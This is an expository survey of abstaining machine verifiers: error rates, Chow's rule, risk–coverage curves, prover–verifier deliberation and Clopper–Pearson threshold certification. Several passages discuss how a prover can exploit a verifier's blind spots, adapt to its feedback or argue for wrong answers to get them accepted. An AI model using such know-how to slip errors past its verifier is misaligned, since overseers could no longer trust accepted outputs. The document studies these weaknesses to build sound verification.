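# Selective prediction and conformal guarantees for machine verifiers that abstain

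## Verifiers that may abstain, and the errors a guarantee can bound

A machine verifier is a program that judges whether another system's output, such as a proof, an exam answer or a piece of code, is correct. The system that produces the output is called the prover, a term from the theory of interactive proofs. Exact verifiers exist for some outputs. The proof assistant Lean, for example, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. But most mathematical writing is in ordinary prose, for which the verifier is usually a learned model that makes mistakes.

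A verifier can abstain, meaning that it declines to decide and passes the case to a person or a stronger model. Selective prediction studies such systems. Statistical methods can then use labelled examples to bound how often an accepted case is wrong. Some of these methods come from conformal prediction, which turns any score into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. But "how often" can mean several things, and a bound on one of them may reveal little about the others.

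### A checker of worked solutions

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual task for a model that checks worked solutions to mathematics problems. The verifier receives a problem and a candidate solution, sometimes with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and returns a grade from 0 to 7 along with the errors it found. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests verifiers that write out a chain of reasoning and finish with "correct" or "incorrect" instead of a grade.

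A score can also come from sources other than a written judgement. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, fitted simple classifiers to signals produced as the model wrote the solution, such as the probabilities it gave its own words or its internal activations. Another possible score is the number of times a solution passes repeated checks. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) runs its verifier five times and accepts an olympiad solution only if it passes every time, which amounts to a threshold of five out of five.

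A verifier with two thresholds accepts a solution if its score is above the upper one, rejects it if the score is below the lower one, and abstains in between. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) instead has the model answer TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN and give a confidence between 0 and 1. A guarantee about accepted cases depends only on the upper threshold, because rejected and undecided solutions both count as not accepted. Much of the literature therefore uses a single threshold. Abstaining differs from rejecting in that someone has to spend time on the undecided solution. A verifier's coverage is the share of cases it accepts.

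The threshold comes from a calibration set of graded solutions that were not used in training. The user chooses a tolerated error rate α, and the procedure picks the most permissive threshold that the graded solutions support. A small calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, so many procedures also include a failure probability δ, the allowed chance that the bound fails for this reason. The procedure assumes that calibration cases and later cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Grading takes a lot of work when an expert has to read each solution. Balaji used 67 to 158 calibration problems per model, about as many as a person could grade by hand.

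Learned verifiers without the option to abstain accept many invalid proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 machine-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level that experts had already judged. In results from July 2026, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Accepting invalid proofs was the main weakness across the models tested, and it is the error that a guarantee on accepted cases has to control.

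### Three rates from the same counts

Suppose a verifier receives 1,000 solutions, of which 800 are right. It accepts 612 solutions, of which 600 are right and 12 are wrong. Those 12 mistakes give three different error rates, depending on the denominator.

Joint error is the probability that a case is both wrong and accepted, which here is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. Selective error is the probability that a case is wrong given that the verifier accepted it, which is 12 in 612, or about 2%. The false-acceptance rate is the probability that the verifier accepts a case given that the case is wrong, which is 12 in 200, or 6%.

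The names for these errors vary widely between papers. Selective error is often called "selective risk", and precision is one minus selective error. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls joint error "generalized risk", and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) calls it "accepted-error mass". Many benchmarks, including that of Kong and colleagues, report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false-acceptance rate.

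The relevant error rate depends on who is using it. In a medical example from Traub and colleagues, a patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted needs the selective error, because the declined cases are no longer relevant to that patient. Joint error describes the system before anyone knows which cases it will accept, and Traub and colleagues recommend it for comparing methods across many thresholds. In the running example, a student who receives an accepted solution faces a 2% risk that it is wrong, while a school that submits 1,000 solutions should expect 12 accepted mistakes.

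Joint error equals selective error times coverage, so a verifier can lower it by accepting fewer solutions. If a verifier accepts one of 1,000 solutions and that solution is wrong, its joint error is only 0.1%, but its selective error is 100%. The meaning of a guarantee of "at most 1% error" therefore depends on which of the two errors it bounds.

### The same verifier with a weaker prover

Suppose the prover's accuracy drops to 20%, perhaps because the problems are harder. The verifier still accepts 75% of right solutions and 6% of wrong ones.

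| Out of 1,000 solutions | Prover right 80% of the time | Prover right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 600 of 800 | 150 of 200 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 12 of 200 | 48 of 800 |
| Coverage | 61.2% | 19.8% |
| Joint error | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Selective error | 2.0% | 24.2% |
| False-acceptance rate | 6% | 6% |

Selective error has risen twelvefold, to about 24%, though nobody has exploited anything and the verifier is exactly as good at telling right from wrong as it was. Bayes' rule gives the reason. Write p for the prover's accuracy, t for the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts, and f for the false-acceptance rate. Then

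selective error = (1 − p)·f / ((1 − p)·f + p·t).

Among accepted solutions, the odds of wrong against right are (1 − p)/p multiplied by f/t. The verifier's ratio, f/t, stays at 0.08, but the prover's ratio, (1 − p)/p, rises from 1/4 to 4, so the odds increase sixteenfold. To bring selective error back to 2% at the same t, the verifier would have to accept 3 of the 800 wrong solutions instead of 48.

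The verifier is more useful in the second case, where the prover is weak. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the accuracy of the prover alone. The gain is 18 percentage points with the strong prover and 56 with the weak one. Filtering raises accuracy most where the accepted solutions are least reliable, so a large gain does not mean that the selective error is low.

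Balaji saw this kind of drift in real data. He set thresholds on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and applied them unchanged to the same models' answers on other reasoning tasks. Across 72 combinations of model, task and score, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task's overall error rate was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. The scores had also become less informative, so these results don't isolate the effect shown in the table. On the new tasks, accepted answers were wrong nearly as often as all answers (the median ratio was 0.94).

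The table's assumption that acceptance rates are fixed is a simplification. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's solutions and found that stronger provers make errors that are harder to catch. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker model tended to contradict itself, while the stronger one more often made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

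A better prover lowers selective error by making fewer mistakes, but raises it if the verifier accepts a larger share of the mistakes that remain. If the prover in the running example improved to 95%, it would produce 50 wrong solutions per 1,000, and the verifier could accept 14 of them, a false-acceptance rate of 28%, before selective error returned to about 2%. One has to measure whether a real improvement lowers selective error for each pair of prover and verifier, because the false-acceptance rate is an average over a particular prover's mistakes.

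### Averages and worst cases

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each wrong output its own probability of acceptance. The verifier almost never accepts some errors and almost always accepts others. A kind of wrong output that it accepts with confidence is a blind spot. An overall acceptance rate of 6% could mean that each of the 200 wrong solutions had a 6% chance of passing, or that 12 were certain to pass and the other 188 certain to fail.

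The two possibilities have much the same effect with the original prover, but very different effects once the prover changes what it produces. Suppose each of the 12 accepted mistakes divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the verifier overlooks this every time. If a prover builds this flaw into all its solutions, the verifier will accept all of them.

Soundness rules this out. A verifier is sound if the probability that it accepts a false claim stays within a stated bound for every false claim and every strategy the prover might follow. In the running example, the claim is that the submitted solution is correct. The verifier with the division flaw has a false-acceptance rate of 6% on the first prover's work, but the only bound that holds for every false claim and every strategy is 100%.

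Lu (2026) gives a small programming example in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*. The task is to repair a function that looks up an item in a list of three and should return a default value when the index is out of range. A checker that tries the indices 0, 2, 3 and 4 accepts a patch that guards only against indices that are too high. At index −1, the patched function returns the last item instead of the default. The checker is deterministic, so running it again will not catch the error. Because of cases like this, Lu advises anyone auditing a verifier that average agreement with the truth is not enough to establish soundness.

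Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the distinction to sort earlier work. They separate guarantees that limit the acceptance of false claims no matter what the prover does from those that only limit an error rate averaged over many tasks. The first group includes classical interactive proofs and recent "self-proving" models, whose soundness must hold against every prover even though their success in proving true claims is only an average. The second group includes the selective classifier that Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017, which bounds selective error with high probability for new cases from the same distribution as the labelled data. It also includes methods that monitor an AI agent with calibrated evaluator scores, because their guarantees depend on how well the calibration data represent deployment. Most learned verifiers of mathematics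 solutions have no guarantee, only a measured average, which Zhang and colleagues point out can hide systematic failures.

Their own theorem is of the first kind. The probability of ever accepting a given false claim is at most a level chosen in advance, however the prover adapts its answers. They also call this level δ, but in a calibration procedure δ is the chance that the sample is misleading. The theorem needs no calibration data because it relies on checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, such as testing a conference schedule against a randomly drawn requirement. However, somebody has to establish that chance for each kind of task. A language model can serve as the checker only if its probability of passing a false claim has a bound that holds for every prover strategy, and a calibration set does not provide such a bound.

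An average-case guarantee is often all that a user needs. If the prover is honest, or does not adapt to the verifier, its future mistakes will probably resemble its past ones, so a graded sample of past mistakes is informative about future ones. The case for relying on such a guarantee is weaker when the prover receives the verifier's feedback. According to *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026), a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances as the generator adapts to it.

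### The appeal of declining

Nobody knows how to build a learned verifier that is right about every piece of mathematical prose. Abstention seems to require much less, because the verifier only has to give the hard cases low scores so that someone else can settle them. Rabanser (2025) argues in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that a system cannot count as safe or accountable unless it can signal when it is likely to be wrong, and that an explicit option to decline lets the system act on that signal. Declined cases can go to a human expert or a more powerful model, or be sent back for more data. In the running example, 388 of the 1,000 solutions need another look, including 200 that are correct. With the weaker prover, 802 need another look.

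There is some evidence that language models can do this usefully. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model defend an answer while a second challenged it. They reported the answer only if the second model accepted it and the first had never changed it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier reported answers to 77% of the questions. Of those answers, 84.2% were right, about 30 percentage points more than on the remaining questions. GPT-5.4 with a smaller model from the same family as verifier reported answers to only 43% of the questions, but 97.6% of them were right. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, however, the accuracy gap between accepted and rejected answers disappeared or reversed for some weaker pairs of models. Sedoc and colleagues do not claim that the method is formally sound,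 since a language model acting as verifier may miss a flaw in a persuasive argument.

Blind spots are the difficult case for abstention in general, because a threshold removes cases with low scores, and a blind spot consists of wrong outputs with high scores. Can a verifier that abstains below a score threshold set from labelled cases stand in for one that is right on every input? If it can when the prover's outputs don't depend on the verifier, can it still do so when they depend on what the verifier accepts?

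## The reject option and the risk–coverage curve

A verifier that may abstain needs a rule for when to do so. C. K. Chow derived the optimal rule in two papers, the first in 1957 on machines that read printed characters and the second in 1970. The rule assumes that the designer knows all the relevant probabilities. Later work mostly deals with cases where the designer has only a score.

### Chow's rule

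Suppose that accepting a wrong solution incurs a loss of 1, accepting a right one incurs no loss, and abstaining on either incurs a loss of c. Let r be the probability that a particular solution is wrong, given all the information available to the verifier. The expected loss from accepting that solution is r, so accepting is at least as good as abstaining when r is at most c. Because the total loss is a sum over solutions, choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each one also minimises the expected total loss.

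Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If an expert's check costs $20 and a wrong acceptance costs $1,000, then c is 0.02, and the verifier should accept only solutions that are at least 98% likely to be right. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the same rule for a score in log-odds, where the threshold is log((1 − c)/c), which in this example is log 49, or about 3.9.

When a verifier can also reject solutions outright, the rule is to accept if the probability of correctness is above 1 − c, reject if it is below c, and abstain in between. This assumes that wrong rejections and wrong acceptances are penalized equally and that c is below one half. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule doesn't require knowing the exact probability. With c at 0.2, for example, the verifier accepts a solution whether it is 88% or 96% likely to be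 right, so it is enough to know that the probability is above 80%.

Many users can't assign a penalty to an abstention, but they can name an error rate they will tolerate or the number of cases their experts have time to read. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that the same kind of strategy is best whether the user fixes the penalty for abstaining, the highest tolerable selective error or the lowest tolerable coverage. The strategy accepts cases whose individual risk is below a threshold, declines those above it and, if necessary, decides at random on cases exactly at the threshold. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's 1957 paper had already solved the version with a limit on abstentions.

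However, the threshold on individual risk is not the same as the target for selective error. Suppose 900 solutions each have a 1% risk of being wrong and another 100 each have an 8% risk. Accepting all 1,000 gives 17 expected mistakes, or 1.7%, so a user with a 2% target should accept the riskier group too. But under Chow's rule with c = 0.02, the verifier would decline that group.

All of this requires r to be the true probability, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible to know exactly in practice. Verifiers face a further difficulty because r depends on the prover as well as the verifier, as the running example showed.

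In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured how far the learned scores of process reward models, which score a solution step by step, are from true probabilities. Users often read such a score as the probability that the model writing the solution will reach the right answer. To estimate the real probability, they had the model finish each partial solution many times and counted the successes. The scores tended to be too high, particularly for weaker models and for problems harder than those in the reward model's training data. The reward model has no information about which model will finish the solution, so it cannot adjust its score to that model.

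If a verifier gives a score of 0.98 to a case whose true probability is 0.90, Chow's rule with c = 0.02 will accept it at an expected loss of 0.10, five times the loss from abstaining. A higher threshold fixes this if every score is too high in the same way, but no single threshold works if the errors differ between kinds of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and got better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. A verifier that is overconfident about geometry but not about algebra would likewise need a separate threshold for each.

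### A curve from ten solutions

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a selective classifier as a predictor paired with a selection function. For each input, the selection function gives the probability that the system commits to its prediction instead of abstaining. In most applications, this probability is 1 if a confidence score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. When a verifier checks a prover's solution, the solution serves as the prediction and the verifier supplies the selection function.

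Each threshold gives one value of coverage and one of selective error. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the risk–coverage curve. The table lists the points on the curve for ten graded solutions, seven right and three wrong, sorted by the verifier's score. Each row shows the result of accepting that solution and everything above it.

| Score | Grade | Coverage | Selective error | Selective error with a perfect ordering |
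|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | wrong | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.74 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 0% |
| 0.66 | right | 80% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.52 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 22% |
| 0.35 | right | 100% | 30% | 30% |

With no abstention, selective error is 30%. Raising the threshold to 0.81 lowers it to 17%, but raising the threshold further increases it again, because a wrong solution has the highest score and the verifier discards only right ones. No threshold brings selective error down to 10%. If the verifier had given that wrong solution its lowest score instead, it could have accepted five solutions without a mistake. Joint error does not show the problem, since it stays at 10% as the number of accepted solutions falls from six to one.

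Across the whole population of cases, selective error can't rise in this way if the score is a true probability. *Odds Law* explains that raising the threshold then removes the riskiest accepted cases, so the average risk of the rest stays the same or falls. A sample of ten can still show a rise by chance, since even a true probability of 0.99 leaves a 1% chance of a mistake. The high-threshold end of any measured curve is the least certain part because it depends on the fewest cases. With thousands of graded solutions, a rise at that end would point to a blind spot.

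Two verifiers with the same overall accuracy can have very different curves. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared ways of scoring a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. At a selective error of 10%, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions when the score was the average log-likelihood of the answer, but 46.3% when the score came from the model checking its own answer. The improvement from self-checking was much smaller on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and a plain sum of log-likelihoods did better there.

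A risk–coverage curve can also be flat. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that detect made-up references in papers. Abstaining did not lower one tool's false-alarm rate, which was 5.1% on all references and 5.6% on those where it gave a verdict.

### Ranking and calibration

A score is calibrated if 90% of the cases with a score of 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other value. It ranks well if right cases tend to score higher than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other. If the verifier gave all ten solutions in the table a score of 0.7, it would be perfectly calibrated on them but useless for choosing between them. Squaring the verifier's scores would change their calibration but not their order, so the risk–coverage curve would stay the same.

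Chow's rule needs a calibrated score, at least near the threshold, because it compares the score with a cost. Calibration is unnecessary if the user sets the threshold by counting mistakes among graded solutions. A score of 0.81 then serves only as a position in the ranking, and the grades show how often solutions above that position are wrong. Franc and colleagues therefore require only that a score rank cases by their true risk.

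Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that recalibration doesn't change which cases are accepted at each level of coverage if it keeps the scores in the same order. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With many classes this can reorder a few cases, but it never does for a verifier that chooses only between "correct" and "incorrect". Such a verifier's probability of "correct" depends only on the difference between two outputs, and dividing by a constant keeps those differences in the same order.

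On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling made the scores much better calibrated but hardly changed selective performance. Averaging five networks trained from different starting points did improve selective performance, because averaging can change the order of the cases. Histogram binning, another standard calibration method, can worsen it by giving many cases the same score, which discards their order.

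### The distance from a perfect ordering

The last column of the table shows the accuracy the verifier would have if it ranked every right solution above every wrong one. If a share a of all solutions is right, a verifier with this perfect ranking accepts only right solutions until coverage reaches a. Beyond that point it has to accept wrong ones too, and its accuracy on the accepted solutions at coverage c is a/c. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this ideal accuracy and the real one the selective-classification gap. At 60% coverage the gap in the table is 17 percentage points. At full coverage it is always zero, because the verifier accepts every solution regardless of ranking.

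They bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

- Noise in the labels, when even the best predictor could not be sure of the answer.
- The shortfall of the predictor from the best possible one on the accepted cases.
- Ranking error, which is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases at a given coverage.
- Chance variation from a finite sample, which shrinks with the square root of its size.
- Practical imperfections such as incomplete training and, above all, a difference between training cases and later ones.

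In their experiments, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve, and noisier labels lowered the curve. Results also got worse when the test images were corrupted or, in a cancer-detection task, came from a different hospital. The terms interact. A larger network, for example, often both predicts and ranks better. The list is therefore more useful for finding causes than for measuring how much each one contributes.

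The gap is simpler to explain for worked solutions to mathematics problems. Each solution is either right or wrong, so label noise comes only from graders' mistakes and disagreements. The ideal curve already accounts for the prover's accuracy, so the rest of the gap comes from ranking error and, in a small sample, chance variation. At 60% coverage in the table, the verifier accepted one wrong solution and left out two right ones. Replacing the wrong one with either of them would close the gap.

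A verifier that ranked every correct solution above every incorrect one would, with the right threshold, accept all the correct solutions and no others. Abstention can be useful even if the verifier mixes up correct and incorrect solutions over most of its score range, as long as enough solutions get high scores and few of those are incorrect.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a way to detect ranking error by training a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence scores do, those scores leave out usable information. If it does no better, that is weaker evidence that the scores leave nothing out, because the second model may miss the same mistakes.

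### Answering only where every hypothesis agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a selective classifier could make no mistakes. They assumed that the labels contain no noise and that the true rule belongs to a known class of candidate rules. The learner keeps every rule that fits all the labelled examples it has been given. It answers a new case only if all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise abstains.

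Suppose the true rule is a cutoff on a line, with everything above it right and everything below it wrong. The examples at 2 and 4 are wrong and those at 7 and 9 are right, so the cutoff lies between 4 and 7. The learner can safely answer for 3 or 8, but it abstains at 5, which is right under some possible cutoffs and wrong under others.

This strategy never errs, because the true rule is always among the remaining hypotheses and so agrees with any unanimous answer. No other strategy that guarantees zero error can cover more. If another strategy answered at 5, one of the remaining hypotheses would contradict it, and that hypothesis could be the true rule.

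The price is in coverage. For a finite class of N hypotheses and m independent examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

coverage ≥ 1 − (N·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ at 5%, the learner answers at least 92.8% of cases. With a million hypotheses, it would need about 1.4 million examples for the formula to guarantee even 50%. Ordinary learning, which tolerates a few mistakes, needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed cases where coverage is as low as the formula allows, up to a constant factor, so the steeper requirement is not an artefact of the proof.

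For infinite classes of rules, there may be no coverage at all. El-Yaniv and Wiener placed the data on two facing arcs, with a straight line between them as the true rule, and showed that the unanimous region has probability zero however many examples the learner sees. But if the cases come from a finite mixture of Gaussian distributions, the learner can guarantee useful coverage for straight-line rules.

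This selection function guarantees zero error on each accepted case, not just on average, and does so without thresholding a confidence score. The guarantee therefore holds even if an adversary picks the test cases, although coverage may then collapse. But it holds only if the true rule is in the class. Nobody can name a manageable class of rules that is certain to contain the correct judgement of mathematical prose, and in a very large class some hypothesis will disagree with the others about almost every new solution.

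Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, dropped the assumption that some hypothesis is perfect. Their learner abstains on a region that shrinks as the data grow. Under a technical condition on the learning problem, it can match the best hypothesis in the class on the cases it answers, including that hypothesis's mistakes. The exact strategy generally requires too much computation, so they approximated it.

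### Prover–verifier deliberation

Language models also allow a selection function based on a conversation instead of a number. Sedoc and colleagues' version, prover–verifier deliberation, uses two existing models with no further training. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with a one-sentence statement, three to five claims that can be checked separately, and a short argument. The verifier reads these, but not the prover's private reasoning, and then accepts the answer, rejects it because of a clear flaw, or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier responds again. If the verifier has neither accepted nor rejected an answer after twelve turns, the attempt counts as a rejection.

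The system reports an accepted answer only if the prover never changed it, because a change suggests the prover was unsure. In one example about designing a test for a retrovirus, the prover claimed that the virus's RNA had to be copied into DNA before sequencing. The verifier objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. The prover kept its answer but weakened the claim, saying that copying is the standard method for clinical kits, and the verifier accepted.

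Each pair of models gives a single point, not a curve, because the outcome is either "report" or "don't report". The table shows the results on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and on Humanity's Last Exam.

| Test | Prover | Verifier | Coverage | Reported answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
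| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5, told to challenge by default | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
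| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

High precision can come mostly from the prover. In the run with Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 94.4% of the GPQA questions correctly. Accuracy among reported answers was 97.3%, a small improvement that required withholding many correct answers. A stricter verifier made more difference for Sonnet. The instruction to challenge by default cut the error among reported answers from 15.8% to 10.1%.

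With Sonnet, a simpler method had higher precision and coverage than the stricter deliberation. Sedoc and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and reported one only if all eight agreed. This gave 91.5% precision at 72% coverage, but took eight model calls per question instead of about six. The two methods catch different mistakes. Of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed, the stricter deliberation withheld 8, and where both methods reported an answer, 96.3% of the answers were right.

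On Humanity's Last Exam, the signal reversed for the pair of Sonnet and Haiku. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims in areas where it had some knowledge and accepted claims it could not assess. If so, its blind spot would cover most of a subject. The strongest pair separated good answers from bad ones overall, but 41% of its reported answers were wrong, and in engineering its signal also reversed (31.2% right against 55.6%, on only 25 questions).

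Sedoc and colleagues describe such a failure as a warning that needs no ground truth. But calculating the difference in accuracy between reported and withheld answers requires knowing which answers are right. Someone using Sonnet and Haiku on new questions of that difficulty would see only that the verifier accepted 31% of the answers.

The method also assumes that the prover defends its own best answer. In two further tests, Zhang and colleagues instructed the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. This is encouraging, but a prover told to argue for a wrong answer is a weaker opponent than one trained to get wrong answers accepted.

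These precisions are measured, not guaranteed, even for an honest prover and questions of the same kind. The 97.6% for GPT-5.4 comes from two mistakes among 85 reported answers. The interval formula that Sedoc and colleagues use for their own results gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.2% for the corresponding selective error.

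## Certifying an acceptance threshold with high probability

Two mistakes among 85 reported answers give a measured selective error of 2.4%, but the true rate could easily be higher. Certifying a threshold therefore starts with fixing a tolerated error rate α. A threshold passes only if the graded calibration sample is strong enough evidence that its selective error is at most α. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that sample, the chosen threshold has a selective error of at most α.

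For a given prover and threshold, selective error is fixed but unknown, whereas δ refers to the draw of the calibration sample. Suppose 100 schools each grade their own sample of the same prover's work and set their own thresholds, with α at 2% and δ at 10%. On average, at least 90 of them will meet the 2% target. The rest have drawn a misleading sample and have no way of knowing it from their data. (Guarantees on average error, such as conformal risk control, promise less about any single sample.)

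According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), this kind of control does not depend on model quality or the data distribution. A verifier with a poor score can still get a valid certificate, but it will accept few cases or none.

### One threshold

For a threshold that the user chose before looking at the calibration set, each graded solution is either not accepted, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses this division to derive the distribution of the errors. If the graded solutions are independent draws and the verifier accepts n of them, each accepted solution is wrong with probability R, the selective error, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased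 coin.

The Clopper–Pearson upper limit, published in 1934, turns an error count into a bound on R. If the n accepted solutions contain e errors, the limit is the value U that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) · U^j · (1 − U)^(n − j) = δ.

The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the selective error rate were U. If the true rate were above U, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below δ. The true rate therefore exceeds U in at most a fraction δ of samples, and the threshold passes if U is at most α.

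For the two mistakes among 85 answers, the limit at δ = 10% is 6.1%, which is low enough to certify a target of 10% but not 5%. In the running example, 12 errors among 612 accepted solutions give a limit of 2.9%, so the verifier passes at a 3% target but fails at 2%, even though its measured error is just under 2%.

The binomial argument assumes that cases are independent, which is slightly stronger than assuming exchangeability. Solutions to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence. Balaji therefore used one solution per problem in each run.

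### Several thresholds

The user wants the most permissive threshold that passes and has to try several to find it. Each attempt adds a chance that a bad threshold passes because of a lucky sample. With the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, the user tests each of G thresholds at δ/G. The probability that at least one of the G limits is too low is then at most δ, so the guarantee holds for whichever threshold the user picks.

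Choosing between verifiers requires the same correction. The pair with two mistakes in 85 had the highest precision of the five set-ups tested on GPQA Diamond. If it is chosen for that reason, δ has to be divided among all five, which raises the upper limit on its error rate from 6.1% to 8.6%.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) used this approach to give neural networks a certified reject option. Its algorithm sorts m labelled cases by confidence and runs a binary search for the most permissive threshold that passes. The search takes about log₂ m steps (13 tests for about 5,000 images), and the algorithm splits δ over these steps instead of over all m possible thresholds.

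They started from a network that classified 93.5% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset correctly. With α at 1% and δ at 0.1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, where an answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's five best guesses, they certified a 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage. They had thousands of labelled images for certification, while there may be only a hundred graded cases for a verifier of mathematical solutions.

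### The smallest sample that can pass

If the accepted solutions contain no errors, the condition for passing reduces to (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α)).

With α and δ both at 10%, the right side is 21.9, so certifying a single fixed threshold takes at least 22 accepted solutions with no errors. Testing twenty thresholds leaves each test a δ of 0.5%, which raises the minimum to 51. Balaji calls this minimum the certification floor. Each error among the accepted solutions raises the number required.

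| Errors among the accepted solutions | Accepted solutions needed, one threshold | Accepted solutions needed, twenty thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 51 |
| 1 | 38 | 72 |
| 2 | 52 | 90 |
| 3 | 65 | 106 |

A sample that only just passes has a measured error rate well below the target. For example, three errors in 65 is 4.6%. Balaji calculates that if 5% of accepted solutions are wrong, certifying an error rate of at most 10% with twenty thresholds takes about 195 accepted solutions.

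The minimum number of accepted solutions depends strongly on the target. Certifying one threshold takes 114 accepted solutions with no errors for a 2% target and 230 for a 1% target. With δ split over ten thresholds, the same formula gives minimums of 44 for a 10% target, 21 for 20% and 13 for 30%.

All these numbers count accepted solutions, and the user has to grade more solutions than that to get them. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a limit on coverage that holds for any amount of data. If the prover's error rate μ exceeds α, any verifier that meets the target has to abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the cases. At most a fraction α of the accepted cases can be wrong, so the remaining errors must be among the declined cases.

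The weaker prover in the running example is wrong 80% of the time, so the verifier must decline at least 78% of its solutions to meet a target error rate of 10% among those it accepts. Even with a perfect verifier, it takes about 110 graded solutions to find 22 correct ones, and about 255 to find 51.

### Testing in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (2021) treats choosing a threshold as testing several hypotheses. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that its selective error exceeds α, and the user certifies the threshold only if a test on the calibration data rejects this hypothesis. The user can limit the chance of a false rejection by splitting δ among the thresholds or by using fixed-sequence testing. In fixed-sequence testing, the user orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, tests each at the full δ, stops at the first failure, and adopts the last one that passed.

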